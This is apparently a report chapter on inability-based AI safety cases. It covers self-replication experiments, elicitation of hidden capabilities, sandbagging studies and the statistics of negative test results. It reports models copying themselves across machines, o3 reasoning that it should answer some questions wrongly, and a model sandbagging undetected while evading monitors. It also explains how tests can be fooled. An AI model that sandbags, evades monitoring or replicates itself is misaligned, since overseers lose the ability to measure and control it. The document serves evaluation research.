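An easiest-first argument covers only attacks that somebody can describe. Goemans and colleagues therefore divide all possible attacks into conventional attacks, which resemble past ones, and novel attacks, which don't. The developer has nothing to test for novel attacks, so Goemans and colleagues ask for evidence of three other things: monitoring of the system and the wider threat landscape, a procedure for revising the safety case, and an emergency plan for taking the system offline.

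They acknowledge that harm could spread faster than anyone notices it, and that a company has strong reasons not to withdraw a product. If the developer has published the weights, it cannot withdraw the model at all.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), which approaches the subject from safety engineering, objects that the template attaches evidence directly to the claim about novel attacks, with no argument in between. That argument would be hard to supply, because good monitoring shows that a developer might catch a novel attack, not that the model can't enable one. This half of the template is a control argument, and the tests in the other half should not be counted as support for it.

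Feakins and colleagues also criticise the focus on the moment of deployment. They argue that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, not because test flights don't crash. This is a fair objection to relying on inability tests alone, but it doesn't weaken a valid rule-out.

Few developers of leading models could complete the cyber argument today. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) reports that leading systems complete a substantial minority of realistic attack tasks, including moving through business-style networks. AISI has found that the length of cyber tasks models can finish on their own doubles every few months. The template is still useful for weaker models, and developers can reuse its structure for other harms.

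### RepliBench and the parts of self-replication

AISI's RepliBench, published in 2025, uses proxy tasks to test for autonomous replication. In this scenario, a model sets up working copies of itself without human help. The 20 groups of tasks cover four areas: obtaining the weights, obtaining computing power, installing a copy on it, and keeping access to it. In one task, a model has to buy computing power from a cloud provider.

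According to Air and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had more than a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 groups. On a subset of 11 groups, AISI saw the best score rise from under 5% in early 2023 to over 60% for two models by summer 2025. Models were best at obtaining money and computing power, and had more trouble installing a copy and keeping it running.

AISI describes the tasks as simplified versions of the real actions and warns that success at them doesn't guarantee success in the real world. Simplification is an advantage when the aim is to rule a capability out. Models in early 2023 failed even the easy versions, which was good evidence that they could not replicate unaided. The 2025 scores no longer supported that conclusion, but they didn't establish that models could replicate unaided either.

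The tasks also differ in what failing them would exclude. A model that can't buy computing power might break into somebody else's machines, as the models in Palisade's experiment did. In the fault tree for the 30-day scenario, the buying task concerns only the route through money. Failing to keep a copy running would exclude much more, since every route requires a running copy.

An overall score doesn't show this difference. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) combines success rates on sub-tasks into an estimate of a model's ability to replicate. This is convenient for comparing models but can mislead anyone trying to rule something out, because the weakest necessary step matters more than the average. In Palisade's experiment, Claude Opus 4's success rates on eight steps averaged about 78%, counting only the runs that had reached each step. It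 completed the whole sequence in 6% of runs, because it was poor at copying the weights and at the steps after that.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) graded RepliBench as weak evidence against autonomous replication and a study by Pan and colleagues as weak evidence for it, and called the overall picture "speculative". According to Air and colleagues, a model in the Pan study that was given direct access to the target machine copied itself in 70% of attempts. Uuk and colleagues stress the gap between completing component tasks and replicating under realistic obstacles. Their assessment covers models up to mid-2025, and newer results have closed part of that gap.

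### Replication in 2026

Palisade's experiment, published in May 2026, tested the steps as a single sequence. Claude Opus 4.6 completed the sequence in 81% of the runs it did not refuse, compared with 6% for Opus 4, released nine months earlier. OpenAI's models went from 0% with GPT-5 to 33% with GPT-5.4. The Claude and OpenAI models installed copies of an openly available Qwen model because they had no access to their own weights. Qwen3.6-27B copied its own weights, and in one trial it spread through a chain of four machines on three continents in under three hours with no human help.

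Each server had one planted weakness and no defences, and the models were told which machine to attack. Air and colleagues think finding suitable machines on the open internet is probably the main remaining obstacle. A frontier model acting on its own would also have to get its weights out of its developer's systems, which the experiment did not test.

*AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, October 2026) describes Anthropic's tests of replication on cheap household devices. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer completed many of the separate steps but made mistakes when combining them. A stronger open model, GLM-5.2, replicated from start to finish in simplified tests. With the devices' password protection switched off, it reached all eight simulated devices in four of five trials (Saxton, 2026, *A language model on the computer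 that runs my lights*). Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they improve at their past rate.

Leading models can therefore now install a copy of themselves on a poorly defended machine. To rule out the 30-day scenario based on inability, a developer has to show either that the model can't get its weights out or that the copy can't survive for a month while people try to shut it down.

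### Which component to test

The best component to test belongs to every minimal cut set, has no easy substitute, takes few resources to test, and is not something models are about to acquire. Few components meet all four conditions, so the choice usually involves compromises, as it does in the 30-day scenario.

| Component | Needed on every route? | Cost of a test | Prospects |
|---|---|---|---|
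| Model copies its own weights out | No, a person could take them | Moderate, using a mock network | Uncertain |
| Copy stays in operation for 30 days | Yes | High | A weak point for models in 2025 |
| Model gets money for computers | No | Low | Among models' strengths by 2025 |
| Model breaks into computers | No | Low | Present against weak targets |
| Model recruits an accomplice | No | High, because it needs human participants | Uncertain |

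Staying in operation is logically the best thing to test, but it is among the most expensive. Testers can partly solve this problem by starting with a cheaper one-day trial, since a copy cannot run for 30 days in a row without getting through the first. If every copy in repeated trials fails within a day, testers don't need to run the longer test.

However, the trial must be no harder than the real scenario. The people hunting for the copy must be no better at finding it than the people who would hunt for it in reality. If an accomplice could look after the copy in the real scenario, the testers should provide one. In general, testers should give the model anything that a substitute could supply, so that a failure reveals something the model would still lack with that help.

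The last of the four conditions is easy to neglect. Showing that today's model lacks a component can support a decision about that model, but if leading models will probably have the component in three months, the developer will soon need another argument. Testing for a component on which models are improving slowly may save work, even if it is less convenient.

### Cheap tests first

When several components are all necessary, one missing component settles the matter, and testers can stop as soon as they find it. Suppose three independent tests cost $1,000, $10,000 and $100,000, and have a 40%, 50% and 60% chance of finding their component absent. Running all three costs $111,000. Running them from cheapest to dearest, and stopping at the first absence, costs on average:

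$1,000 + (0.6 × $10,000) + (0.6 × 0.5 × $100,000) = $37,000

The expensive test happens only in the 30% of cases where both other components appear to be present. Running it first, and then the other two in ascending order of cost, would raise the average cost to $102,800, even though it is the test most likely to find a missing component.

The best order for running tests is by cost divided by the chance of finding an absence, lowest first. Running the cheapest test first can waste money if nearly every model passes it. Suppose two tests have costs a and b and chances p and q of finding an absence. Running the first and then, if it finds no absence, the second costs a + (1 − p)b on average, while the opposite order costs b + (1 − q)a. The first order is cheaper when qa < pb, which is the same as a/p < b/q.

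Testers can stop early only when the components are joined by AND. If an OR gate joins several routes, they have to check every route. They also have to check every evaluation setting in the cyber template. Automated tests cost less than experiments with people, but a model that fails alone might still help a person succeed, so the experiments with people are still needed after the model fails the automated tests.

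Stopping at the first failure saves effort, but each test is another chance to clear a dangerous model by mistake. If a model has all three components, and each test has an independent 5% chance of missing its component, the model has a 14% chance of failing at least one test, which would end the investigation. Testers who stop at the first failure should therefore use some of the effort they saved to try to overturn that result.

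## Getting the model's best performance before calling it unable

GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows (a common type of memory error in software) in a set of security tests called CyberSecEval 2. Researchers on Project Naptime then gave the same model better scaffolding, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when allowed several. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, cite this case to show how misleading a low score can be. The 5% score would have been a poor reason to rule out an attack, because it reflected a weakness in how the model was tested.

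A failed test shows only that one set-up did not produce the behaviour. The set-up includes the prompt, the tools, the time limit, the number of attempts and the scoring. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that evaluate AI, describes a capability claim without such details as "really just a claim about a testing configuration". If the model has the ability but the set-up did not bring it out, the result is an elicitation failure, and any argument that rules out a threat scenario because the model lacks that ability has a false premise.

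### Two imaginary models

A look-up table that holds only the correct answers to a biology test would get full marks on that test but would have no answer to any other question.

Suppose a model recognises every test question, sends those questions to a weak part of itself, and uses its full ability on everything else. It would fail the test but do the same work well for its users.

Nobody thinks real models work in either of these ways, but the two cases show that answers alone can't establish what a model can do, because each case produces exactly the answers that would mislead testers. Testers also have to assume that the model treats test questions much as it treats similar questions elsewhere.

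That assumption is easier to check when a model passes. Testers can expose the look-up table by writing a few new questions, but the other model would recognise those as a test too. To expose it, testers would have to make the test indistinguishable from ordinary use, examine the model's internal workings, or retrain it and see whether its score jumps.

### Why a capable model fails

Most elicitation failures have more ordinary causes than a model's ability to detect tests, and testers can often recognise those causes from the records of a run.

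| Cause | Typical sign | First remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines, or stops without explanation | Use a version trained not to refuse |
| Weak prompt | It misreads the task, ignores the answer format or leaves part of the work to a person | Rewrite the prompt |
| Missing tools | Error messages, or long calculations by hand | Supply or repair the tools |
| Too little time or too few attempts | Runs end at a limit, or scores keep rising with the budget | Raise the limits |
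| Broken test environment | Crashes, missing files, correct answers marked wrong | Fix the fault and run again |
| Recognition of the test | The model's reasoning mentions an evaluation | Make the test more realistic |
| Sandbagging | It fails easy tasks but passes harder ones, or improves sharply after very little training | Fine-tune it on the task |

The ordinary causes of failure can have large effects. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, read hundreds of logs, which record what a model saw and did at each step, and compared their findings with published evaluation reports. On some benchmarks, tool-use errors accounted for more than half of the failed tasks. Adding missing tools often improved performance by over 10%. A scoring bug in HCAST, a set of software tasks, led testers to underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5 by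 16%.

Kirgis and colleagues also examined τ-Bench Airline, in which a model handles requests from an airline's customers. Its strictest measure is how often a model succeeds at the same task in five out of five attempts. Errors and ambiguities in the tasks had caused that measure to understate the performance of leading models by nearly 50%.

An outright refusal is easy to recognise, but a model may also refuse by stopping work on the task, and many scoring systems record both as failures. Safeguards outside the model cause a similar problem. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reports that in June 2026, flagged prompts in outside tests of Claude Fable 5 never reached the model. In Anthropic's own apps, Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. Testers using the API received a refusal, and could score it as a failure or retry the prompt on Opus 4.8. Neither choice measures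 what Fable 5 can do on those prompts.

Time limits are harder to judge because there may be no natural place to set them. Kirgis and colleagues cite evidence that the performance of cybersecurity agents keeps rising with the logarithm of the amount of text they process, over several orders of magnitude. Suppose a model scores 20% with the amount of text the testers allow, and gains 8 points each time that amount increases tenfold. An attacker who lets it process a hundred times as much text could expect a score of about 36%. A negative result from such a test is therefore meaningful only for a stated amount of text.

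Recognising a test does not by itself make a model do worse. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations appear largely able to distinguish evaluations from real use, but that this had so far affected its behaviour only modestly. Sandbagging also requires the model to underperform. In one log, OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it would be penalised for doing too well on physics questions and should answer some incorrectly.

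A model can hide an ability without any plan of its own. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) point out that developers could cause this by accident. If training meant to remove a dangerous skill is too shallow, it may only suppress the skill. If training discourages only open refusals, the model may learn to do poor work instead of declining. A malicious developer could also train a model to fail an official test.

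### From a failed run to a finding

UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists the main ways to improve a finished model's performance. Testers can prompt it to plan or divide up the task, give it tools such as a command line, have it produce several answers and keep the best, place it in a scaffold, or have several copies criticise one another's work. The institute cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. A test that omits them may therefore measure a much weaker system than the one people will use.

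In March 2024, METR (2024) published a procedure for deciding which failures to fix and which to accept. Its main steps are:

1. **Prepare the model.** Testers train it to follow instructions and use tools, remove its refusals, and provide the best scaffolding they have. If there are several versions, they use the one that scores highest.
2. **Practise on separate tasks.** They run the model on a development set, find the most important causes of failure, fix them and repeat. They can stop once they have dealt with every major type of failure, or have dealt with the top five and find that new types keep appearing.
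3. **Run the real test and read the transcripts.** For each run that fell short, they write down what happened and why.
4. **Correct the avoidable failures.** They fix the fault and run the task again, continue from the point where it went wrong, or count the run as a success.
5. **Check the procedure.** They apply it to a model of known ability and see whether the score is about right.

The procedure depends on sorting failures into three groups. A *spurious* failure has a simple fix that works on nearly any task, as when a bug cuts off the instructions or the model submits an answer without checking it despite having plenty of time. A *real* failure has no obvious fix, as when the model misunderstands a difficult technical concept. A *tradeoff* has a fix that helps on one task but may hurt performance on others. For example, a model may check every step so carefully that it runs out of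 budget, but training it to check less may cause more mistakes on other tasks. Testers correct spurious failures even in the final test, and they may do the same with tradeoffs. They try to overcome real failures during practice, then count any that remain in the final test against the model.

A developer that wants to release a model has an incentive to classify a fixable failure as real. METR therefore recommends that an outside reviewer read the transcripts and check the classification. It also treats a significant drop in the total score after testers exclude or repeat runs as evidence of gaming. METR warns, too, that treating real failures as spurious overestimates the model. For a rule-out, an overestimate is the safer error because it will not clear a dangerous model, though it may keep the developer from releasing a harmless one.

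METR described these recommendations as informed guesses, because it had not yet carried out a full evaluation this way or confirmed that failures fall naturally into the three groups. UK AISI's researchers set a baseline, run a pilot study, keep practice material out of the final test, and report which techniques helped and which did not. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, a checklist for AI companies, recommends giving outside testers at least a helpful-only version of the model, which is trained to help with any request.

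### Experiments with a hidden ability

Testers usually can't tell whether their elicitation has worked, because nobody knows the model's true ability. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, avoided this problem by hiding an ability they could measure. They trained models to perform well if the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. The score with the password gave the true ability, which the researchers then tried to recover without the password.

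One way to express the outcome is as the share of hidden performance that a method recovers. If L is the score of the locked model, U its score with the password, and E its score after elicitation, the share is:

(E − L) / (U − L)

With invented scores of 10%, 50% and 46%, for example, the method has recovered 36 of the 40 hidden points, or 90%.

Fine-tuning, here meaning further training on examples of the task, worked well when the examples were good. On tasks with long written answers, such as programming and mathematics, a single correct demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations. Demonstrations from a weaker model left the score below its true level, however many the researchers used. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this weakens the conclusions Anthropic could draw from its tests of Claude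 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier Claude model.

The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, which requires a way to grade the model's own answers but no demonstrations. In one version, the model produced 640 answers in each of 50 rounds and trained on the best 64. This recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and in criticising faulty code. It did worse in mathematics, where the locked model at first seldom produced a correct answer to learn from. A test of a dangerous skill could have the same problem if the model almost never succeeds at first.

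Hofstätter and colleagues continued this work in *The Elicitation Game* (2025), hiding some models' abilities more thoroughly. Better prompts recovered the hidden abilities on multiple-choice questions. On a programming task, only fine-tuning recovered the more thoroughly hidden ones.

In these experiments the researchers knew there was something to find. Taylor and colleagues removed that advantage in an auditing game. One team prepared five models, of which two underperformed on some tests and three were harmless but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives. The other team had to tell them apart. With 160 person-hours and no permission to train the models, it classified one of the five correctly. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train each model on up to sixteen demonstrations from a stronger one, it classified two correctly, which is still worse than guessing.

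In the same experiment, removing sandbagging worked better than detecting it. Training on one correct demonstration from the relevant test restored the full performance of both underperforming models. It also raised the scores of some harmless models, so an improvement after training did not prove that a model had been holding back. Someone trying to rule out a scenario does not need to resolve that ambiguity. The premise concerns what the model can do, so the tester can use the higher score, whatever the reason for the lower one.

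However, the demonstration had to come from a test on which the models were underperforming. Training on other tests did not restore their scores, and neither did training against refusals. Greenblatt and colleagues had similarly found that demonstrations from one subject brought out hidden ability in other subjects only if the model's ability in the first subject was also hidden. Testers who suspect sandbagging may not know which tasks it affects, so they need demonstrations for every task that the rule-out depends on.

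Real cases may be harder. The locked models followed a simple rule that their makers had added, while a real model might hide an ability for reasons that depend on its circumstances in complicated ways. Greenblatt and colleagues needed two to four times as many demonstrations to undo the lock in a small experiment with models that had learned it from the beginning of training. Taylor and colleagues used only ten models and one team of investigators across their trial and final games, which is too few to estimate how often either kind of error would occur. But sandbagging that a model reasons about openly may be easier to notice than the trained kind.

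Work from 2026 has not produced a reliable detector of sandbagging. Probes are simple classifiers that look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) cites evidence that their performance varies from model to model and that they struggle with types of deception they were not built for. In September, OpenAI reported that when it pushed its GPT-6 Astra model to evade monitoring, the model could sandbag without being noticed. Retraining is still the best remedy. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) notes that supervised fine-tuning already brings out hidden capability wherever researchers have access to the weights. Outside testers who can only send prompts to a model are in roughly the same position as Taylor's investigators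 before they could train anything.

### What a person could get and what the model might do

Developers elicit capabilities for two purposes that need different evidence. Joshua Clymer distinguishes them in the Redwood Research essay *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* *Human-bounding* elicitation establishes an upper limit on the harm a person could get from a model by prompting it, retraining it or building tools around it. *Generalisation-bounding* elicitation establishes an upper limit on what the model might do unprompted if something it encounters in use triggers dangerous behaviour that never appeared in testing.

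Both purposes can arise in the same scenario. In the 30-day example, a thief might use a model's hacking skills to get its weights out of the developer's network, or the model might copy them without anyone asking it to.

For the thief, the developer needs to show that its own testers are at least as good as the attackers they stand in for, mostly by comparing labour, skill and access. Clymer imagines a team of 100 full-time contractors, who are probably more numerous and more skilled than the whole pool of lone terrorists. But the team would be a poor stand-in for everyone who might work on a model with published weights. Barnett and Thiergart add that governments may have more expertise than any testing team, and that they keep the extent of it secret.

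For the unprompted model, hiring more testers doesn't answer the main question, which is whether the model behaves in the test as it would in use. Clymer describes two ways to argue that it does. The developer can argue that sandbagging is unlikely, because the model can't work out that it would be a useful strategy, its scores fit the trend set by earlier models, and it does better on easy problems than on hard ones. Otherwise the developer can argue that training has removed any sandbagging. That argument requires three things to be true:

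- If the model would underperform on the test tasks, it would also underperform on the training tasks.
- The training penalises underperformance.
- Training removes the behaviour that it penalises.

Each can fail. Suppose a developer trains the model on five dangerous tasks and tests it on five others. If the model underperforms only on a test task about colluding with other models, the underperformance never occurs during training. The penalty fails if people can't recognise or demonstrate the model's best possible performance, which becomes more likely as models overtake human experts. Even a well-designed penalty may not remove rare underperformance, because rare failures barely affect the model's average score.

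When Clymer wrote the essay, he thought that models were not yet capable of carefully targeted sandbagging. After OpenAI's result for GPT-6 Astra, developers of leading models can no longer rely on that assumption. OpenAI was pushing the model to evade its monitors, so the result is evidence of ability, not of any inclination to sandbag in ordinary tests. A developer could still argue that a model *would not* sandbag, but that is an argument about the model's dispositions. The main advantage of a claim of inability was that nobody had to know what the model would try to do, and a developer loses that advantage if the claim depends on an argument about dispositions.

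### From a lower bound to a practical upper bound

Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluations can establish a lower bound on a model's abilities but never an upper bound. A model that fails a test might still succeed with more training, better scaffolding or a new way of interacting with it, and there is no principled way to tell when elicitation is as good as it could be. A model can also learn from material it receives during a task, so one that falls slightly short on each part of a dangerous job might learn enough along the way to complete it. They think more thorough testing of the present kind can't overcome this limit.

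This is correct as a statement about proof, but ruling out a scenario in practice requires only that it be improbable enough to disregard. Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluations could in principle assess misuse of an existing model if the testers are better than any attacker at finding its dangerous abilities, though they thought the evaluations of 2024 fell well short of this standard. Developers have some advantages over attackers, such as access to versions without safety training and the freedom to fine-tune, but they lose these advantages if somebody steals the weights.

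The reply to their argument is that strong elicitation together with a safety margin can support a practical upper bound. Suppose experts judge that an attack requires a score of at least 60% on some test, and successive rounds of elicitation raise a model's score from 22% to 35%, then 39%, then 40%. The gains have nearly stopped, and adding a margin of 15 points still leaves the model below the threshold. If the scores had instead been 22%, 31% and 40%, the model would still be gaining 9 points a round, and three more rounds at that rate would take it past 60%.

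METR's guidance asks testers to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and that any margin they have used is large enough. Ideally, another team then tries to beat their score. The results of such attempts are the best basis for choosing a margin. If rival teams have gained as much as 12 points on earlier models, a margin of 5 is too small. Improvements made after testing need a separate allowance.

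Sometimes the scores don't level off. When METR tested OpenAI's o1 models, a little work on the scaffolding raised scores substantially, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable. METR concluded that it could not confidently set an upper bound in the time it had. GPT-4 Turbo's first score in CyberSecEval 2 is a more extreme case, because no reasonable margin added to 5% would have reached the later 100%. A margin is useful only after serious elicitation.

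The reply is also much stronger for misuse than for a model acting on its own. Contests between teams of testers show how much people can get out of a model, but they can't reveal an ability that no team knows how to look for. Fine-tuning has the same limit, since people can't write demonstrations of a type of attack that nobody has discovered. AI systems have proved mathematical results that human experts had tried and failed to prove, so abilities beyond the testers' own are a practical concern. For a model acting unprompted, a developer can reasonably claim an upper bound on skills that people can demonstrate and check, but has much less basis for claiming one on other skills.

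### How companies have justified their rule-outs

Critics have accused companies of both weak elicitation and weak explanations. Stein-Perlman (2025) examined reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, and found that the companies usually did not explain why their results meant a model was safe. OpenAI's o3 matched or beat human experts on three biology tests and nearly saturated a fourth, yet OpenAI placed it below its threshold for high biological risk without explaining what result would have put it above. DeepMind supported its claim about Gemini 2.5 Pro with six multiple-choice tests and no human scores for comparison. Anthropic repeatedly observed that Claude Sonnet 4 was less capable than Claude Opus 4, but it thought Opus 4 might be dangerous, so the comparison could not show that Sonnet 4 was safe.

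Weak elicitation can produce scores well below what a model can achieve. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic reported 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 for its successor, Sonnet 3.7, but METR had already obtained 0.51 from the older model. DeepMind's score on its only test of AI research skill rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when DeepMind recalculated it to allow several attempts.

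Stein-Perlman acknowledged choosing the worst cases because companies published too little for a systematic comparison. Anthropic had cautioned that its RE-Bench scores were not directly comparable with METR's. One reader replied that the tests of the time demanded little long-term memory or continuous learning, so a high score might not mean much in the real world. This is a fair reason to doubt that strong results show danger. But a company that has cited the same tests as evidence of safety still needs to state a score that any dangerous model would exceed.

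System cards, the reports that developers publish about a model's tests and safeguards, show some improvement in 2026. In July, Anthropic tested a helpful-only version of Claude Opus 5 on running a campaign of covert political influence, and reported that it remained well below the capability needed to run one autonomously. Testing only the released model, which refuses such work, would have measured its refusals. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI instead counted refusals as successes, so that its scores give a conservative upper estimate of what the model could do. Neither practice guards against sandbagging.

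Companies also make fewer claims that their models lack dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in that family as having high capability in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, so the case for releasing them rests on safeguards in those areas. The card rules out high capability only in AI self-improvement.

Anthropic still argued by comparison in June, when it concluded that Claude Sonnet 5 does not cross the company's threshold for automated AI research because it was less capable than Claude Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation. This argument works only if Mythos 5 is itself below the threshold and the tests brought out Sonnet 5's abilities as fully as Mythos 5's. If both conditions hold, the inference is stronger than the one about Sonnet 4, but each condition needs evidence that the comparison can't provide.

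Other judgements have become openly less certain. In its June card for Mythos 5, Anthropic decided that the model doesn't cross the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It added that without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September, a helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored within the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic noted that the test relies on simulation and appears saturated, meaning that models now score too close to the maximum for it to tell them apart. These limitations are equally good reasons not to treat the score as proof of a dangerous ability and to stop using the test to rule one out.

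## Working out how much a negative result is worth

A model that fails every attempt at a test might still have the component. The testers may have made too few attempts to see a rare success, or their elicitation may have failed. Anyone who wants to disregard a scenario needs to calculate the probability of each separately, because extra attempts reduce only the first.

### What a run of failures excludes

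Suppose a model attempts a task n times and each attempt succeeds independently with probability p. The probability that every attempt fails is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the largest p for which such a record would still turn up at least 5% of the time. For 100 failures:

1. (1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05
2. 1 − p = 0.05^(1/100) = 0.9705
3. p = 0.0295, or about 3%

Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives nearly the same answer, a shortcut that statisticians call the rule of three.

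| Attempts, all of them failures | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

The 95% is a property of the test. A model that succeeds 3% of the time would fail all 100 attempts in only about one such test in twenty. The chance that this particular model's rate is below 3% may not be 95%, because it also depends on how likely the model was to have the component before the test.

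The formula requires independent attempts, and test suites often break this condition. Suppose the 100 attempts consist of ten tries at each of ten tasks, and the model either always solves a given task or never does. The nine repeats of each task then add no information, so the testers have only ten independent results, and the bound on the share of such tasks the model can do is 26%.

A success rate that looks negligible in testing can matter a great deal in use. Suppose people use a model five million times in a month, and one use in a thousand gives it an opportunity to do something harmful. If it succeeds at 1 in 1,000 of those 5,000 opportunities, on average, there would be about five successes a month, and the chance of at least one would be over 99%. Testers who made 100 attempts at the same task would have had a 90% chance of seeing none. To be 95% confident that the expected number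 of successes in a month is below one, the testers would need to see the model fail about 15,000 times in a row, or three times for every opportunity.

Few realistic tests are practical to run 15,000 times. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) suggests breaking a task into smaller steps to estimate the success rate when the task is so hard that current models never complete it. If a model succeeds at three successive steps 20%, 10% and 5% of the time, its rate for the whole task is 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.1%. Testers can measure each step with a few hundred attempts by starting the model from a point where the earlier steps are complete. The product applies only to the route they divided into steps, and a model that found a shortcut would succeed more often than this estimate.

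### Choosing the number of attempts

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi develop this arithmetic into a formal test in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (ICML 2026). The developer first chooses a safety threshold p₀, the lowest success rate that would count as too high, and then assumes that the model's rate is at least p₀. The developer may call the capability absent only if the results would be very improbable under that assumption. "Absent" therefore means "below the threshold", and the test is one-sided because it checks only for that. The burden of proof is on the developer, as it is in a safety case.

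A model can succeed once and still pass the test, if the developer plans for more attempts. With a threshold of 0.1%, allowing for one success raises the number of attempts needed from 2,995 to about 4,740. The developer has to set the number of attempts and allowed successes beforehand, because someone who keeps extending a test until the result looks good will sometimes clear a model that should have failed.

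Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also describe a sequential version that lets testers check the results after every attempt without this problem. It uses the sequential probability ratio test, which compares how likely the results so far would be under two success rates. Suppose the threshold is 1%, the alternative is a harmless rate of 0.1%, and the testers accept about a 5% risk of clearing a model at the threshold and a 10% risk of failing to clear a harmless one. Each failed attempt multiplies the ratio in favour of the lower rate by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009. Each success divides it by ten, which cancels about 254 failures. The testers can declare the capability absent once the ratio reaches 18, which takes 320 failures in a row.

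A fixed-length test with the same limits on error needs 473 attempts and allows one success. A fixed-length test of 299 attempts that allowed no successes would also keep the first risk to 5%, but it would fail to clear the harmless model about a quarter of the time. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report that the sequential method needs up to 40% fewer attempts on average when the capability is absent.

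They applied their tests to published evaluation data and found that several widely cited evaluations with negative findings were underpowered: they included too few attempts to support the policy claims made alongside them. For example, a model with a 1% success rate would fail all of 50 attempts 60% of the time. A developer that makes such claims about many capabilities at once needs still more attempts, because each claim is another chance to be wrong. One of the corrections they derive, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error among the claims. For ten claims at a success-rate threshold of 0.1%, each capability would need 5,296 failures in a row.

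Testers often judge a model by the most dangerous level at which any test detected something. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) treats that judgement as a random quantity that depends on how sensitive the tests are. Suppose a model has reached level 4 on a danger scale, and each level has one test that detects the ability 70% of the time. The testers then have a 30% chance of placing the model at level 3 or lower, and a 9% chance of placing it at level 2 or lower. Repeating the level-4 test three times would reduce the 30% to about 3% if each repeat is a fresh chance to detect the ability. It isn't if the model is hiding the ability, or if every repeat has the same fault.

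### Doubt that more attempts can't remove

If the testers' set-up never brings out the component, perhaps because the model is sandbagging or a necessary tool is missing, the model will fail every attempt, whether there are 100 or 100,000. Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis after new evidence, can account for this possibility.

Suppose there is a 30% chance, before testing, that a model has the component. If it does, and the testers elicit it properly, each attempt succeeds 5% of the time. The model fails all 100 attempts. The probability of that record for a properly elicited model with the component is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. It helps to picture 1,000 models in this position:

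- 700 lack the component, and all of them fail every attempt.
- 300 have it. If elicitation certainly works, about 1.8 of them fail every attempt.

Of the 701.8 models with a clean record of failure, 1.8 have the component, which is about 0.25%.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the whole set-up fails to elicit the component. Then 30 of the 300 models that have the component fail every attempt for that reason, and about 1.6 of the other 270 do so by bad luck. So 31.6 of the 731.6 models that fail every attempt have the component. That is 4.3%, which is 17 times the probability that remained without this fairly small doubt about elicitation.

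| Attempts, all failures | Chance the component is present, if elicitation surely worked | The same, with a 10% chance that the set-up failed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 20 | 13% | 15% |
| 50 | 3.2% | 6.8% |
| 100 | 0.25% | 4.3% |
| 200 | 0.0015% | 4.1% |
| No limit | 0 | 4.1% |

Unlimited failed attempts would reduce the figure in the last column only to 30/730, or 4.1%. If the testers instead halved the chance of a failed set-up to 5% and the model still failed 100 attempts, the figure would be 2.3%.

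In general, let π be the chance of the component before testing and e the chance that the set-up fails for a model that has it. The chance that the component is present after n failures is:

πL / (πL + 1 − π), where L = e + (1 − e)(1 − p)ⁿ

L, the probability that a model with the component would fail every attempt, is at least e. The results can therefore reduce the odds that the component is present by a factor of at most 1/e. If the chance of a failed set-up is 10%, that factor is at most ten, however many attempts fail. This limit does not depend on π, so it is useful to people who disagree about how dangerous the model was likely to be.

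The chance e applies only to models that have the component, and it may be higher for them than for models in general. A model skilled enough to carry out a dangerous plan may also be skilled enough to recognise a test. Checks on weak or harmless models can therefore make elicitation look more reliable than it is for models that have the component.

Testers can estimate e by trying their procedure on models with known abilities, as METR recommends, or on models whose abilities somebody has deliberately hidden. The sampling bounds also apply to this estimate. If the procedure finds the ability in all 20 models tested, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is still 14%.

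A set-up that lowers the success rate is less of a problem than one that makes success impossible. If the 10% risk is that the set-up cuts the success rate from 5% to 0.5%, the remaining probability is 2.7% after 100 failures and about 0.03% after 1,000. More attempts can make up for a slightly clumsy prompt but not for a missing tool that every success would require, so testers should ask which fault they are worried about before running more.

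### Where the starting probability comes from

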